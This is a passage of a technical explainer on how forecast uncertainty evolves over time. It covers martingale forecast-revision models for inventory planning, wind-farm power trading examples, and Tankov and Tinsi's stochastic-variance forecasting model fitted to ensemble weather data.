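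A similar formula applies to fat tails, and it includes three times the squared revision of the variance. When the mean stays at 50 and the variance moves by 4 in either direction, the fourth central moment exceeds that of a normal distribution with the same variance by 3 × 4² = 48. A forecaster who is unsure how uncertain the next forecast will be should therefore give the current forecast fatter tails.

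### When the spread adds information

In some forecasting problems, the spread tells the user nothing that the lead time or the expected value doesn't already reveal.

Weighing a parcel several times on a scale of known accuracy is one of them. Suppose the sender's first guess has a standard deviation of 100 g, each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 g, and everything is normal. After n readings the variance is

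1 / (1/100² + n/20²).

The standard deviation is 19.6 g after one reading and 10 g after four, whatever the readings are. Their values affect only the mean, so the sender could calculate the variance after each reading before switching on the scale. The same is true of all linear Gaussian learning, in which normally distributed quantities combine by weighted sums and the forecaster knows the variance of every error in advance.

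This predictability can be a fault in the model. Chen and colleagues describe a normal model for measurements at several sites that are related only by a shared unknown baseline. As data accumulate, the model's predicted correlation between sites shrinks to zero at a rate that depends on the amount of data but not on the measured values. They call this completely unrealistic as a description of what an analyst would believe.

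For a forecast of whether it will rain tomorrow, the probability of rain also determines the spread, so a second number would add nothing. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the expected value is the probability p and the variance is p(1 − p). When p rises from 10% to 50%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, but anyone who knows p can work that out.

Uncertainty about a yes/no event can keep rising for some time even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will win an election only by getting through three weeks without a gaffe. The chance of winning starts at 1/8 and doubles after each week without one, to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Along this path the variance rises from 0.11 to 0.19 to 0.25, then drops to zero. The average variance across all paths still falls,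 because a gaffe usually reduces the chance of winning to zero early on.

A wind farm's expected output is also a fair guide to the spread of the forecast when it is close to zero or full output, but a poor one in the middle of the range. Augenblick and Rabin show that the variance of a bounded quantity is at most the product of the distances from the mean to the two bounds. If a farm can produce at most 100 MWh and its expected output is 98 MWh, the variance is at most 98 × 2 = 196, so the standard deviation can't exceed 14 MWh. If its expected output is 50 MWh, the standard deviation could be anything up to 50 MWh.

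When a forecaster doesn't know how noisy the observations are, their spread helps to estimate the noise. If the sender knows nothing about the scale's accuracy, readings of 498 g and 502 g should produce a narrow distribution, and readings of 400 g and 600 g a wide one. The formula for a scale of known accuracy would give the same distribution for both pairs, because both average 500 g.

A mixture of ordinary and unusual cases can have the same effect. Suppose a train is on time 98% of the time, an hour late 1% of the time and two hours late 1% of the time. Its delay has a standard deviation of 13 minutes. If the operator announces that the train has broken down, the on-time case is ruled out and the standard deviation rises to 30 minutes. The expected delay also jumps, from about 2 to 90 minutes, but that doesn't determine the new spread. If the operator had instead announced a replacement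 train in exactly 90 minutes, the expected delay would be the same but there would be no spread.

The train's probabilities are a version of an example by Chen and colleagues, in which the variance rises because the news rules out what the forecaster confidently expected. Such news does not always raise the variance. They prove that learning that a normally distributed quantity lies within some distance of zero always reduces its variance, even if its mean is far outside that range, and that a tighter limit reduces it more.

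Weather at the wind farm can also switch between regimes, or periods with different patterns. Output at noon might be close to 50 MWh in a settled westerly flow, but near 35 or 65 MWh if a front is due then. The expected value is 50 MWh in both regimes, and only the spread differs.

### Larger revisions to come

The variance is zero once the output is known, so summing the variance identity from now until then shows that the current variance equals the expected sum of all future squared revisions of the mean. This sum includes the final step from the last forecast to the measured output. When the wind farm's variance rises from 25 at 6 pm to 225 at midnight, the expected sum also rises ninefold.

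The owner can't tell from the total when the revisions will come. An owner deciding whether to wait for the 6 am forecast needs to know how much of the uncertainty will be gone by then, and that can differ between two cases with the same midnight forecast. If the expected variance at 6 am is 9, the coming revision has a variance of 225 − 9 = 216, so its standard deviation is 14.7 MWh. If the expected variance at 6 am is still 200, the revision has a standard deviation of only 5 MWh, and most of the uncertainty will be resolved too late to trade.

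*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) uses this difference. It defines a period's suspense as the variance of the next period's beliefs, so a tied election with no polls due this week has a lot of uncertainty but very little suspense.

Information about a future value often arrives late. Foster and Stine simulate a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a new random shock, and track the probability that the 40th value will be at most 1. The probability hardly moves until about the 25th observation, although the series crosses 1 several times. A shock k steps before the 40th value has a weight of 0.8^k in it, so the last five shocks account for 89% of its variance. A forecaster would therefore be right to issue almost the same wide distribution for more than half of the period.

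### Widening for good and bad reasons

All of these results assume that the forecaster uses correct probabilities and keeps the earlier information. A provider can also widen a forecast by mistake. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, the outcome is a sum of independent shocks with a standard deviation of 1, but the forecaster believes the standard deviation is 2. The expected values are right at every step, but the stated variance is four times the true variance. Checking only the revisions of the mean would miss this error, so a statistical test has to use the whole distribution.

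Suppose a provider switches from the correct model to this faulty one just as the next shock arrives, so that four shocks remain instead of five. The stated variance should fall from 5 to 4, but it rises to 16, and the owner may buy reserves against a risk that hasn't increased.

The opposite switch, from an overconfident model to a correct one, also widens the forecast. The earlier spread was too narrow and the new one is right, so the owner should act on the change even though the weather is the same. The identity doesn't apply across the switch, because the earlier forecast didn't include the possibility that its model was wrong.

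Some errors can only be corrected by changing the model. Chen and colleagues compare two people predicting whether a die will land on one. The first is certain that the die is fair and puts the variance at 5/36. The second has no idea how often it lands on one and starts at 9/36. If a third of a long series of tosses come up one, the second person's variance moves towards 8/36. The first person's stays at 5/36, however long the series, until they stop believing the die is fair.

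Lost data can also widen a forecast. If the link to the turbines fails at 10 pm, the midnight forecast may be wider only because the provider had less to work with. The 6 pm and midnight forecasts could each be calibrated, but the sequence breaks Wilkinson and Ferro's condition that each forecast use at least the information behind the earlier ones. If no important news has arrived since 6 pm, the owner would do better to keep using the older, narrower forecast.

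Small changes in spread may just reflect the ensemble's limited size. The standard deviation of 50 independent runs from a normal distribution varies by about 10% from one set to another, so a change from 5 to 5.5 MWh could easily be chance, but a change from 5 to 15 MWh could not.

The owner can't tell from a single night's forecast whether a standard deviation of 15 MWh comes from a front, a failed data link or a new version of the model, but the provider may be able to tell them. Over many nights, the owner can also count how often a 6 pm standard deviation of 5 MWh grows to 15 MWh or more by midnight. If this happens much more often than one time in nine, the forecasts are inconsistent, though the count alone won't show whether the evening forecasts are too narrow or the midnight ones too wide.

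## Models in which uncertainty shrinks on a fixed schedule

Inventory researchers often model forecasts in a way that doesn't allow uncertainty to widen as the wind farm's did, from 5 MWh at 6 pm to 15 MWh at midnight. In the martingale model of forecast evolution (MMFE), the outcome equals the first forecast plus a series of unpredictable revisions, and the variance of each revision depends only on how much time is left. *Two-Stage Production Planning in a Dynamic Environment* (Graves, Meal and colleagues, 1985) developed the model for an electronics manufacturer that needed to plan production from monthly demand forecasts. Heath and Jackson (1994) developed it independently, extended it to many products and named it in *Modeling the Evolution of Demand Forecasts with Application to Safety Stock*.

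### The outcome as a sum of revisions

Let F₀ be the first forecast of the noon output Y, and let ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ be the revisions, where the last one is the step from the final forecast to the measured output. In the additive form of the model,

Y = F₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Every revision averages zero and is independent of the earlier ones, and revision i has a fixed variance σᵢ². Heath and Jackson also assume that revisions are normally distributed. After k revisions the forecast is F₀ + ε₁ + … + εₖ, and the remaining variance is

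Vₖ = σₖ₊₁² + … + σₙ².

Past news changes the forecast but does not affect Vₖ, so the owner could calculate every future standard deviation before the first revision arrives. The last column of the invented schedule below gives the expected imbalance cost if the owner can trade freely until that time but not afterwards, using the earlier charges of €30 per MWh of shortfall and €10 per MWh of surplus.

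| Time | Variance of the revision arriving then | Remaining variance | Standard deviation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon today | – | 225 | 15 MWh | €191 |
| 6 pm today | 100 | 125 | 11.2 MWh | €142 |
| Midnight | 60 | 65 | 8.1 MWh | €102 |
| 6 am tomorrow | 40 | 25 | 5 MWh | €64 |
| Output measured | 25 | 0 | 0 | – |

The standard deviation falls to 11.2 MWh at 6 pm whether the expected output jumps by 20 MWh or doesn't change at all. The owner also knows in advance that moving the last trade from 6 pm to midnight saves an expected €40, on both settled and stormy days.

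Real days differ more than the model allows. For the earlier mix of calm and uncertain hours, it would give a standard deviation of 11.2 MWh every time, so an owner who relies on it uses a fixed safety margin for each lead time.

### Estimating the schedule from past revisions

Toktay and Wein (1999) point out in *Analysis of a Forecasting-Production-Inventory System with Stationary Demand* that the MMFE describes how an existing forecasting process behaves and can't produce forecasts itself. The user needs an archive of past forecast revisions but doesn't need to know how the forecaster made them.

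Suppose that on four past nights the midnight forecast changed the expected noon output by +10, −6, +8 and −4 MWh. The average of the squares is 54, which is the estimated variance of the midnight revision. If the same four forecasts changed the expected 6 pm output by +8, −2, +10 and 0 MWh, the average product of the two revisions is 43, which is their estimated covariance. It is positive because news that raised one forecast usually raised the other. A real estimate would need far more than four nights.

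The model's covariance matrix holds the variance of the revisions to each target and the covariance for every pair of targets that the forecaster revises at the same time. An owner selling power for a single hour needs only the variances. A retailer whose stock has to last several months, or an owner with a battery, also needs the covariances, because errors in the same direction add up.

A large matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. Heath and Jackson modelled five products at eight distribution centres with forecasts reaching two months ahead, so their matrix was 80 × 80, with 3,240 distinct entries. They estimated it from four years of forecasts and sales, which gave about 48 monthly sets of revisions, so the estimates of many entries must have been rough.

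Even so, the matrix shows roughly when new information arrives. For one product at one site, the main pattern in the firm's traditional forecasts resolved 38.3% of the variability in the month before sale and the other 61.7% in the month of sale. A statistical method that looked four months ahead left only about 12% to be resolved in the month of sale. In simulations of the firm's production and distribution, the statistical forecasts allowed lower safety stocks with little loss of service, while cutting safety stocks under the traditional forecasts brought little benefit. But the archive of statistical forecasts was also simulated, so these savings are what the firm might have achieved with better forecasts.

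Forecast records don't always use the time periods a planner needs. Sapra and Jackson (2014), in *A continuous-time analog of the Martingale model of forecast evolution*, provide a version of the model whose covariance matrix can be rescaled, so a manager with monthly records can simulate weekly forecast revisions.

Adding up variances works only if successive revisions are uncorrelated. Toktay and Wein note that a forecaster who uses a time-series model with the wrong parameters will produce correlated revisions. A forecaster who spreads a large change over two updates to avoid alarming customers will also produce them. If two revisions each have a variance of 100 MWh², their total variance is 200 MWh² when they are uncorrelated and 300 MWh² when their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, an owner who added the variances would put the standard deviation at 14.1 MWh instead of 17.3 MWh.

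### Revisions in percentages

A forecast of 10,000 coats usually changes by more coats than a forecast of 100. The multiplicative form of the MMFE therefore multiplies each forecast by a random factor R:

Fₖ = Fₖ₋₁ × Rₖ.

The logarithm of Rₖ is normally distributed with variance sₖ² and mean −sₖ²/2, which makes Rₖ average exactly 1. If S is the sum of the s² values still to come, the remaining standard deviation is

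Fₖ × √(e^S − 1).

At any given lead time, the standard deviation is thus a fixed percentage of the forecast. Suppose the clothing retailer expects to sell 1,000 coats, with a standard deviation of 30% in spring and 20% at the factory's cut-off date. If the forecast is still 1,000 coats at the cut-off date, the standard deviation will have fallen from 300 coats to 200. It will exceed 300 only if the forecast rises above 1,500 coats, which has a chance of about 2%. Anyone who knows the date and the point forecast can calculate the standard deviation, so it adds no information.

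Neither form suits a wind farm well. Additive revisions can push the forecast below zero or above the farm's 100 MWh capacity. Multiplicative revisions keep it positive, but they set no upper limit and make the spread widest near full output, where it is often narrow. Some modellers modify the additive form to prevent negative forecasts. Schlenkrich, Seiringer and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization*, cut off each revision at plus and minus the current forecast, which keeps forecasts positive without biasing them. *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* (2026) clips errors that would make a forecast negative.

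Hydrologists developed a more general version of the MMFE in 2013, after testing the original on real streamflow forecasts. It allows for biased forecasts and for errors that are not normally distributed. It relies mainly on the normal quantile transform, which replaces each value with the point on the standard normal curve that has the same rank. For example, a value larger than 97.5% of the archive becomes 1.96. The modeller can then apply the MMFE on the transformed scale and convert the results back. Using forecasts made this way improved the operation of a simulated reservoir, and the hydrologists advised paying special attention to the shape of the error distribution.

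Rivers also behave differently from season to season. A modeller with a long archive could estimate one covariance matrix for the spring flood and another for the autumn. The spread would then vary by season, but it still wouldn't widen when the timing of a front became hard to predict.

### When the news arrives

If the owner can trade again, the schedule affects both the expected cost and today's best commitment. Suppose that at noon today the expected output is 50 MWh with a variance of 225, and that the last chance to trade is at 6 am tomorrow. If most of the news comes early, the revisions up to 6 am have a total variance of 200 and the error after the last trade has a variance of 25. If most of it comes late, the figures are 25 and 200. With normally distributed revisions, today's predictive distribution is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation remaining at the last trade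 will be 5 MWh with early news and 14.1 MWh with late news.

If the owner can trade at 6 am at today's price and without fees, today's commitment doesn't matter, because the owner can replace it. The expected imbalance cost is then €64 with early news and €180 with late news. An owner who couldn't trade again after today would expect to pay €191 in both cases. The chance to trade at 6 am is therefore worth €127 with early news and €11 with late news.

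Suppose that each MWh bought or sold at 6 am costs €6 more than trading it today, perhaps because few others are still trading. If F is the probability that output falls below the current commitment, committing one more MWh saves an expected 10 − 40F euros. That exceeds €6 only if F is below 10%. Similarly, buying back a MWh pays only if F is above 40%. The owner should therefore keep the commitment unchanged if it lies between the 10% and 40% quantiles of the 6 am forecast, and otherwise trade until it reaches the nearer quantile.

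Averaging the costs over all possible 6 am forecasts gives today's best commitment.

| | Early news (200/25) | Late news (25/200) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation today | 15 MWh | 15 MWh |
| Standard deviation at the last trade | 5 MWh | 14.1 MWh |
| Expected cost without a later trade | €191 | €191 |
| Expected cost with free later trading | €64 | €180 |
| Expected cost if later trading costs €6 per MWh | €124 | €190 |
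| Best commitment today if later trading costs €6 per MWh | 46.5 MWh | 40.1 MWh |

If the news comes early, the owner will trade at 6 am on about 86% of days and will usually end up committed to a few MWh less than the new expected output. Committing 46.5 MWh today keeps those later trades small. If the news comes late, the owner will trade again on only about 15% of days, so today's commitment has to be close to the 39.9 MWh that would be best if the owner could not trade again.

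Confusing the two cases raises the expected cost moderately, by about €7 if the owner commits 40.1 MWh when the news is early and by about €14 if the owner commits 46.5 MWh when it is late. To tell the cases apart, the owner needs to know how much the forecast usually moves between now and the last trade. The owner can work this out from an archive of past revisions, even if the provider has never published the figure.

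### A second order at a higher price

The coat retailer can add to its first order but can't return coats to the factory. Suppose each coat costs €40 in the spring order and €50 in a late order, and still sells for €100, or €20 at clearance. Federgruen, Liu and Lu analyse this problem in *Sourcing with Demand Updates*. In their model, a signal between the two orders reveals the mean of demand.

If the signal contains no information about demand, the retailer has no reason to pay the higher price later. The best first order is then the ordinary newsvendor quantity, which is still 1,202 coats for a forecast of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300. If the signal reveals demand exactly, ordering one coat too few in spring costs only the €10 price increase, while ordering one too many costs €20. The best first order is then the 10/(10 + 20) = 33% quantile of the forecast distribution, or 871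 coats.

Most cases fall between these limits. The best first order is about 980 coats if the signal resolves eight ninths of the variance, the same share as in the wind farm's early-news case, and about 1,190 if it resolves one ninth. The retailer should order slightly less than it expects to sell in the first case and a good deal more in the second, although the forecast distribution in spring is the same in both.

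Federgruen and colleagues tested their method on data from a national retail chain. Their adjusted quantile did better than the benchmarks for products with a more uncertain signal, such as impulse or trend-driven purchases. For other products, the ordinary newsvendor order performed well. A retailer that learns little between orders can therefore ignore when news arrives without losing much.

In an example in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, a retailer can cancel part of an order for a penalty as well as add to it at a higher price. Like the wind farm's €6 charge, these costs make small changes not worthwhile. *Optimal Ordering Decisions with Uncertain Cost and Demand Forecast Updating* covers a retailer who doesn't know the later price and must weigh the benefit of waiting for a better forecast against the risk of paying more. A wind farm's owner faces the same tradeoff,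 since nobody knows at noon what energy will cost at 6 am.

### Does waiting for news call for caution?

An investor considering an all-or-nothing project that can't be undone may do better to wait if more will be known next year, even if waiting costs something. Expected news tends to favour the choice that keeps more options open. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) uses the same idea to explain why people hold liquid assets, whose value as a reserve depends on how much the holder expects to learn.

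The effect is less reliable when the decision is how much to commit. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a test for whether better information should lower or raise today's commitment. The test depends on how the later value of one more unit committed today varies with the probabilities the decision-maker holds by then. Better information lowers the best commitment today if this function is concave, meaning that its average over the possible news is at most its value at the average probabilities, and raises it if the function is convex.

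The coat retailer's problem meets the test for caution. After the signal, an extra coat in stock is worth the €50 it saves on the second order or the expected revenue from having it, whichever is lower. The expected revenue is a weighted average of €100 and €20, so it is linear in the probabilities, and the lower of a constant and a linear function is concave. Earlier news should therefore reduce the first order, as it does in the calculation above.

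For the wind farm with a late trading charge, the value of one more committed MWh stays between −€6 and €6. The function is therefore neither concave nor convex, and the test is inconclusive. In the example, earlier news raised the best commitment from 40.1 to 46.5 MWh. An owner who assumed that expected news always calls for selling less today would have lowered the commitment when it should have been raised.

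Economists disagree about how often the irreversibility effect fails. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise and that Epstein's test also applies to problems where benefits in one period depend on what happened in another. It agrees that the effect fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

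Companies can also change their operations to decide later. Benetton used to dye its yarn before knitting it. In 1972 it began dyeing finished clothes, so it could wait for better information about demand before choosing colours. But Biçer, Lücker and Boyacı (2022) show in *Beyond Retail Stores* that postponing such a choice can reduce profit. If a company has to move an expensive production step earlier to delay the choice, it spends more money while demand is still uncertain. Even if all steps cost the same, reordering them can lose money when they take different amounts of time.

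### Stock targets that follow the forecast

Retailers and factories with many chances to order often use a base-stock policy, in which they order enough to reach a target whenever stock is below it. When forecasts change, the target has to change with them. This is fairly easy for a single selling season if uncertainty shrinks on a fixed schedule, because a change in the forecast doesn't affect how much uncertainty remains. If the forecast rises by 100 coats, the target should also rise by 100 coats.

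Wang, Atasu and Kurtuluş (2012), in *A Multiordering Newsvendor Model with Dynamic Forecast Evolution*, study a seller who can order several times at rising cost. They prove that the best inventory target is a linear function of the seller's current information in the additive model and a log-linear function in the multiplicative model. The seller can calculate one number for each ordering date in advance, then add it to the latest forecast in the additive model or multiply the forecast by it in the multiplicative model. If the spread of possible demand could change independently of the date and the forecast, the seller would need a different number for every possible spread.

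For a factory that sells every month, Toktay and Wein use a forecast-corrected stock level, which is the stock on hand minus all the demand expected over the forecast horizon. They show that setting production by comparing this level with one target per period is optimal if production capacity is known in advance and the planning period is finite. When forecasts rise, the corrected stock falls and the factory makes more before the extra demand arrives.

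The general problem is much harder because the best order can depend on every forecast in the horizon. A planner with forecasts for 12 months and a stock level has 13 numbers to track, and with only ten possible values for each, there are ten trillion combinations. Iida and Zipkin (2006) therefore had to use simulation and approximate functions in *Approximate Solutions of a Dynamic Forecast-Inventory Model*.

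A simpler choice is a myopic policy, which minimises the cost of the next period affected by the order and ignores later ones. It can fail to minimise total cost when a falling forecast leaves the planner with more stock than the new target. If that can't happen, the planner can always reach the next target, so looking further ahead has no benefit. Lu, Song and Regan (2006), in *Inventory Planning with Forecast Updates*, derive an exact condition for the myopic policy to be optimal, and limits on the extra cost of simpler policies when the best one is too hard to compute. For demand whose mean drifts as a random walk, *Periodic review stochastic inventory problem with forecast updates* proves that the myopic policy is close to optimal.

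Changing the production level was also expensive for the electronics manufacturer in the original work. Graves and colleagues proposed a rule that sets production to the average requirement over a window of n + 1 months. If monthly demand is independent, the variance of production is 1/(2n + 1) of the combined variance of demand and production yield. A five-month window cuts production variance to a ninth of that combined variance, but the variance of planned stock grows roughly in proportion to n. The rule uses only point forecasts, actual stock and a safety-stock target. The size of the forecast errors affects the plan through that target, which the firm can set in advance because the size of the errors follows a fixed schedule.

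### How much planners save

Factories must decide when to produce and how large each batch should be. They usually plan as if the current forecast were certain and make a new plan when it changes. Forel and Grunow (2023), in *Dynamic stochastic lot sizing with forecast evolution in rolling‐horizon planning*, instead used the MMFE to anticipate revisions. In simulations with synthetic and real data, this cut costs by 14% on average. Letting the plan account for later changes in production saved another 3% on average, and up to 10% in some settings.

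They also compared the additive and multiplicative forms when the planner doesn't know how forecasts really evolve. Plans based on the additive form performed better across a wide range of conditions, although most researchers had preferred the multiplicative form.

The size of such savings depends heavily on which planning method is used for comparison. Schlenkrich and colleagues simulated factories whose customers revised their orders over 12 periods according to an additive MMFE. In congested factories without safety stocks, planning for several possible demand outcomes reduced costs by up to 68%. When the factories held safety stocks, planning for a single expected outcome did better. A fixed buffer can thus provide much of the benefit of modelling uncertainty in the plan, as the fixed margin did for the wind farm with moderately unequal charges.

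Some companies' demand data don't fit the martingale assumption. Kordsa, a maker of tire cords and other reinforcement materials, learns about demand from firm orders that customers place in advance. The running total of these orders can only rise, so it drifts upward and is a biased forecast of final demand. Biçer and colleagues include the drift in their model, and their plans raised profits by 135% over a theoretical benchmark that treated each order as a separate newsvendor problem. The benchmark also ignored the links between successive production stages, so it is a weak baseline for judging the forecast model.

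A planner who doesn't trust the covariance matrix can use a method that doesn't need one. *Distributionally Robust Inventory Control When Demand Is a Martingale* assumes only that demand is a martingale with a known mean and range, and finds the ordering policy that minimises expected cost under the worst-case martingale. Under that martingale, demand collapses suddenly at a random time and the stock becomes obsolete. An MMFE with normal revisions, fitted to an archive without such a collapse, would assign almost no probability to one.

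## Models in which uncertainty follows its own random path

In the MMFE and in an early model for wind producers, the forecast moves at random but its spread does not. The wind model, from *Optimal trading policies for wind energy producer* (2016), fixes the shape of the forecast distribution with a single number for each lead time, which the modeller chooses to match the average size of past errors. Tankov and Tinsi let the uncertainty move at random too. They released their model in 2021 and published a journal version, *Stochastic optimization with dynamic probabilistic forecasts*, in 2024.

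### Two quantities and two sources of noise

The model tracks two numbers for one fixed outcome. These are its expected value m and a measure of uncertainty V, which in the simplest version is the variance. Over each short interval dt they change according to

dm = √V · ρ · dW′

dV = −ρ² · V · dt + b · ρ · V · dW.

Here dW and dW′ are independent random shocks, both normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt. The speed of learning, ρ, may depend on the time left. The constant b sets how strongly V moves at random.

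The first equation has no drift, so m is a martingale. Revisions to m are larger when V is high or learning is fast. In the second equation, the first term lowers V at an hourly rate of ρ² times its current value, and the second term moves it up or down at random.

Suppose the wind farm's variance is 25, ρ² is 0.04 per hour and b is 1. Over the next hour, the variance should fall by about 1, to 24. The random part of the change has a standard deviation of 5, so the variance could easily end the hour at 19 or 29. The expected output also changes by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 MWh.

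These numbers satisfy the variance identity because the revision of the mean has a variance of ρ²V = 1 per hour, and V is expected to fall by 1 per hour. A modeller therefore can't choose the size of the revisions and the expected decline in V separately.

In the special case where b is zero, the variance falls on a fixed schedule and the outcome is normally distributed, as in the additive MMFE.

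The variance must reach zero by the time of the outcome. It would never do so if the forecaster resolved the same share of it every hour, so ρ must grow without limit as the outcome approaches. For the variance to fall in a straight line, for example, ρ² must equal one divided by the number of hours left, which is about 4% per hour a day before the outcome and 100% per hour one hour before it.

Because the two shocks are independent, the forecast distribution is as likely to widen after good news about the mean as after bad news, so it is always symmetric in this version of the model. This version can't describe a farm where bad news about output tends to come with a wider spread. That would require correlated shocks, and the formulas below would no longer apply.

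### The distribution that follows

If the owner knew the whole future path of V, the remaining revisions of m would be independent normal amounts with known variances, so the outcome would also be normal. Because the path is random, the outcome follows a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution with the same overall variance.

Tankov and Tinsi prove that for these equations the blend is a Student t distribution with mean m, variance V and 2 + 4/b² degrees of freedom. Its density at x is proportional to

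(1 + b²(x − m)² / 4V)^−(3/2 + 2/b²).

The tails get fatter as b increases, because the degrees of freedom fall. With b = 1 there are 6 degrees of freedom, and with b = 0.1 there are 402, which makes the distribution almost normal.

The constant b also determines how likely the forecast is to widen. The logarithm of V is a random walk with a downward drift, and the standard formula for the highest point of such a walk gives the chance that V ever grows k-fold:

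k^−(1 + 2/b²).

For very large b, this approaches 1/k, the limit that holds for any correct forecaster. The wind farm's standard deviation triples, from 5 to 15 MWh, when the variance grows ninefold. The chance that this ever happens before delivery is 1 in 729 with b = 1 and 1 in 27 with b = 2. A modeller who wants tripling to be fairly common must therefore accept very fat tails.

An explicit formula for the distribution saves a lot of computing. The owner can calculate any quantile from m and V instead of simulating thousands of possible outcomes for every forecast. The saving is larger for a trading plan, which requires the distribution for every forecast that might arrive later as well. The formula also gives the probability density of each past outcome, which the modeller needs to fit the model.

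For a forecast of 50 MWh with a standard deviation of 5 MWh and b = 1, the 25% quantile is 47.1 MWh, compared with 46.6 MWh under a normal distribution. The reserve that keeps the chance of a shortage at 1% is 12.8 MWh, compared with 11.6 MWh under the normal distribution. The fatter tails slightly reduce the owner's safety margin when the charges are moderately unequal, but they increase the reserve needed when the limit on shortages is strict.

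### Three other versions

The second version changes only the random term for V, from b · ρ · V · dW to b · ρ · √V · dW. The outcome then follows a normal inverse Gaussian distribution, again with mean m and variance V. Its tails shrink exponentially, so they are thinner than those of the Student t distribution.

In this version, V's random movements are larger relative to V when V is small. The excess kurtosis, which measures how much fatter the tails are than a normal distribution's, equals 3b²/V, so it grows as the forecast narrows. V can also reach zero before the outcome occurs. It then stays at zero, and the forecaster already knows what the outcome will be.

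Both versions can give negative values, which is fine for temperatures in degrees Celsius but not for wind speeds. For positive quantities, Tankov and Tinsi make the revisions proportional to the forecast:

dm = m · √V · ρ · dW′.

V now measures relative uncertainty. In the version they use for wind speed, the variance is

m²(e^V − 1).

If V is 0.032, the standard deviation is 18% of the expected wind speed. The standard deviation can grow because either V or the expected wind speed rises. V also has to fall slightly faster, at a rate of ρ²(1 + b²/2), to keep the expected square of the outcome a martingale.

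| Version | Possible values | Random term for V | Distribution of the outcome | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student t | Any | b · ρ · V · dW | Student t | V |
| Normal inverse Gaussian | Any | b · ρ · √V · dW | Normal inverse Gaussian | V |
| Log-generalised hyperbolic | Positive | b · ρ · V · dW | Logarithm follows a skewed Student t | Infinite |
| Log-normal inverse Gaussian | Positive | b · ρ · √V · dW | Logarithm is normal inverse Gaussian | m²(e^V − 1) |

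The third version has such a heavy upper tail that its variance is infinite. If output followed this distribution, an owner charged on the squared error would face an infinite expected cost whatever the commitment. Tankov and Tinsi fit the second version to temperature and the fourth to wind speed. To get a distribution of power output, the owner still has to convert the wind speeds with a power curve.

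### Fitting the model to ensemble forecasts

The data cover 273 sites near Paris in January 2015. A new ensemble of 50 runs arrived each day at noon and midnight and reached 48 hours ahead. Each outcome at noon or midnight therefore had four forecasts, with lead times of 48, 36, 24 and 12 hours. Tankov and Tinsi fitted the model to forecasts from 3 to 21 January and tested it on 22 to 31 January.

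They first corrected the ensemble separately at each lead time, using a method meteorologists call ensemble model output statistics. The expected value is a₀ + a₁ times the ensemble mean, and they estimated a₀ and a₁ by linear regression of the outcomes on the ensemble mean. The variance is c + d times the ensemble variance, where c is the part that doesn't depend on the ensemble's spread. They chose c and d by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed outcomes most probable.

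Next, they held these coefficients fixed and estimated one value of b for all lead times, again by maximum likelihood. The estimate was 0.035 for wind and 0.719 for temperature. The two values aren't directly comparable because V is in squared degrees for temperature and has no unit for wind.

Finally, they estimated ρ by comparing successive forecasts of the same outcome. For temperature, they used the average ratio of the later variance to the earlier one. If the variance falls by an average of 27% in 12 hours, for example, ρ is about 0.16, with time measured in hours. The estimates ranged from 0.160 to 0.180 for temperature and from 0.153 to 0.171 for wind.

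The wind estimates rely on a weaker signal, the average change in the logarithm of the expected wind speed, which should be slightly negative if the expected wind speed is a martingale. At the fitted values, this average is about −0.4% over 12 hours, while individual revisions have a standard deviation of about 9%. The training data cover only 38 twelve-hour periods, and neighbouring sites share most of their weather. With 38 independent revisions, the standard error would be about 1.5%, several times the size of the signal.

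Judging roughly by the forecast intervals, the estimated speed of learning seems about right, though somewhat high. In the training period, the average 90% interval for wind speed narrowed by 29% between 48 and 12 hours ahead, while the fitted rates imply a 38% narrowing.

The fit doesn't cover the final 12 hours, when ρ has to rise steeply, because Tankov and Tinsi used only lead times that are multiples of 12 hours, although the ensembles also covered shorter ones. If ρ stayed constant at 0.16, more than half of V would remain after 24 hours. An owner who trades until shortly before delivery would have to include the shorter lead times to estimate how quickly the remainder of V disappears.

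### Forecast scores

The raw ensembles were too narrow, since too many outcomes fell near or beyond their edges. The correction lowered the average CRPS (lower is better) at every lead time for temperature and at all but the longest for wind.

| Lead time | Wind, raw | Wind, corrected | Temperature, raw (°C) | Temperature, corrected (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.450 | 0.372 |
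| 24 hours | 0.095 | 0.056 | 0.481 | 0.437 |
| 36 hours | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.538 | 0.485 |
| 48 hours | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.752 | 0.639 |

The wind scores, which are for the logarithm of wind speed, fell by about half at 12 hours but rose by a quarter at 48 hours. At least part of the worsening at 48 hours comes from errors in the expected value, because the correction also raised the mean squared error there, from 1.633 to 1.795. The correction was fitted to 19 days in January, and the bias it estimated did not carry over to the next ten days.

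These scores test the forecast at each lead time separately, so they don't show whether V moves from one forecast to the next as the equations require. They also compare a raw ensemble with a corrected one, and a correction with the right average width but no day-to-day variation might have achieved much of the same improvement.

In the test period, the average 90% interval for wind speed was wider 36 hours ahead (3.38 metres per second) than 48 hours ahead (3.25), and temperature showed the same pattern. The model does not predict this, because the intervals of correct forecasts shouldn't widen on average as the target time approaches, though individual ones may. Tankov and Tinsi suggest that the behaviour of the forecasts may have changed between the training and test periods.

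The correction itself may also have caused the widening. These are its fitted variances for wind, in squared metres per second:

48 hours: 0.240 + 0.798 × ensemble variance

36 hours: 0.951 + 0.160 × ensemble variance.

If the ensemble variance stays at 0.5, the corrected variance still rises from 0.64 to 1.03. The corrected variance rises whenever the ensemble variance is steady and below about 1.1. Working backwards from the average interval widths suggests that the ensemble variance fell in the test period, from roughly 0.9 at 48 hours to 0.6 at 36 hours, while the corrected intervals widened.

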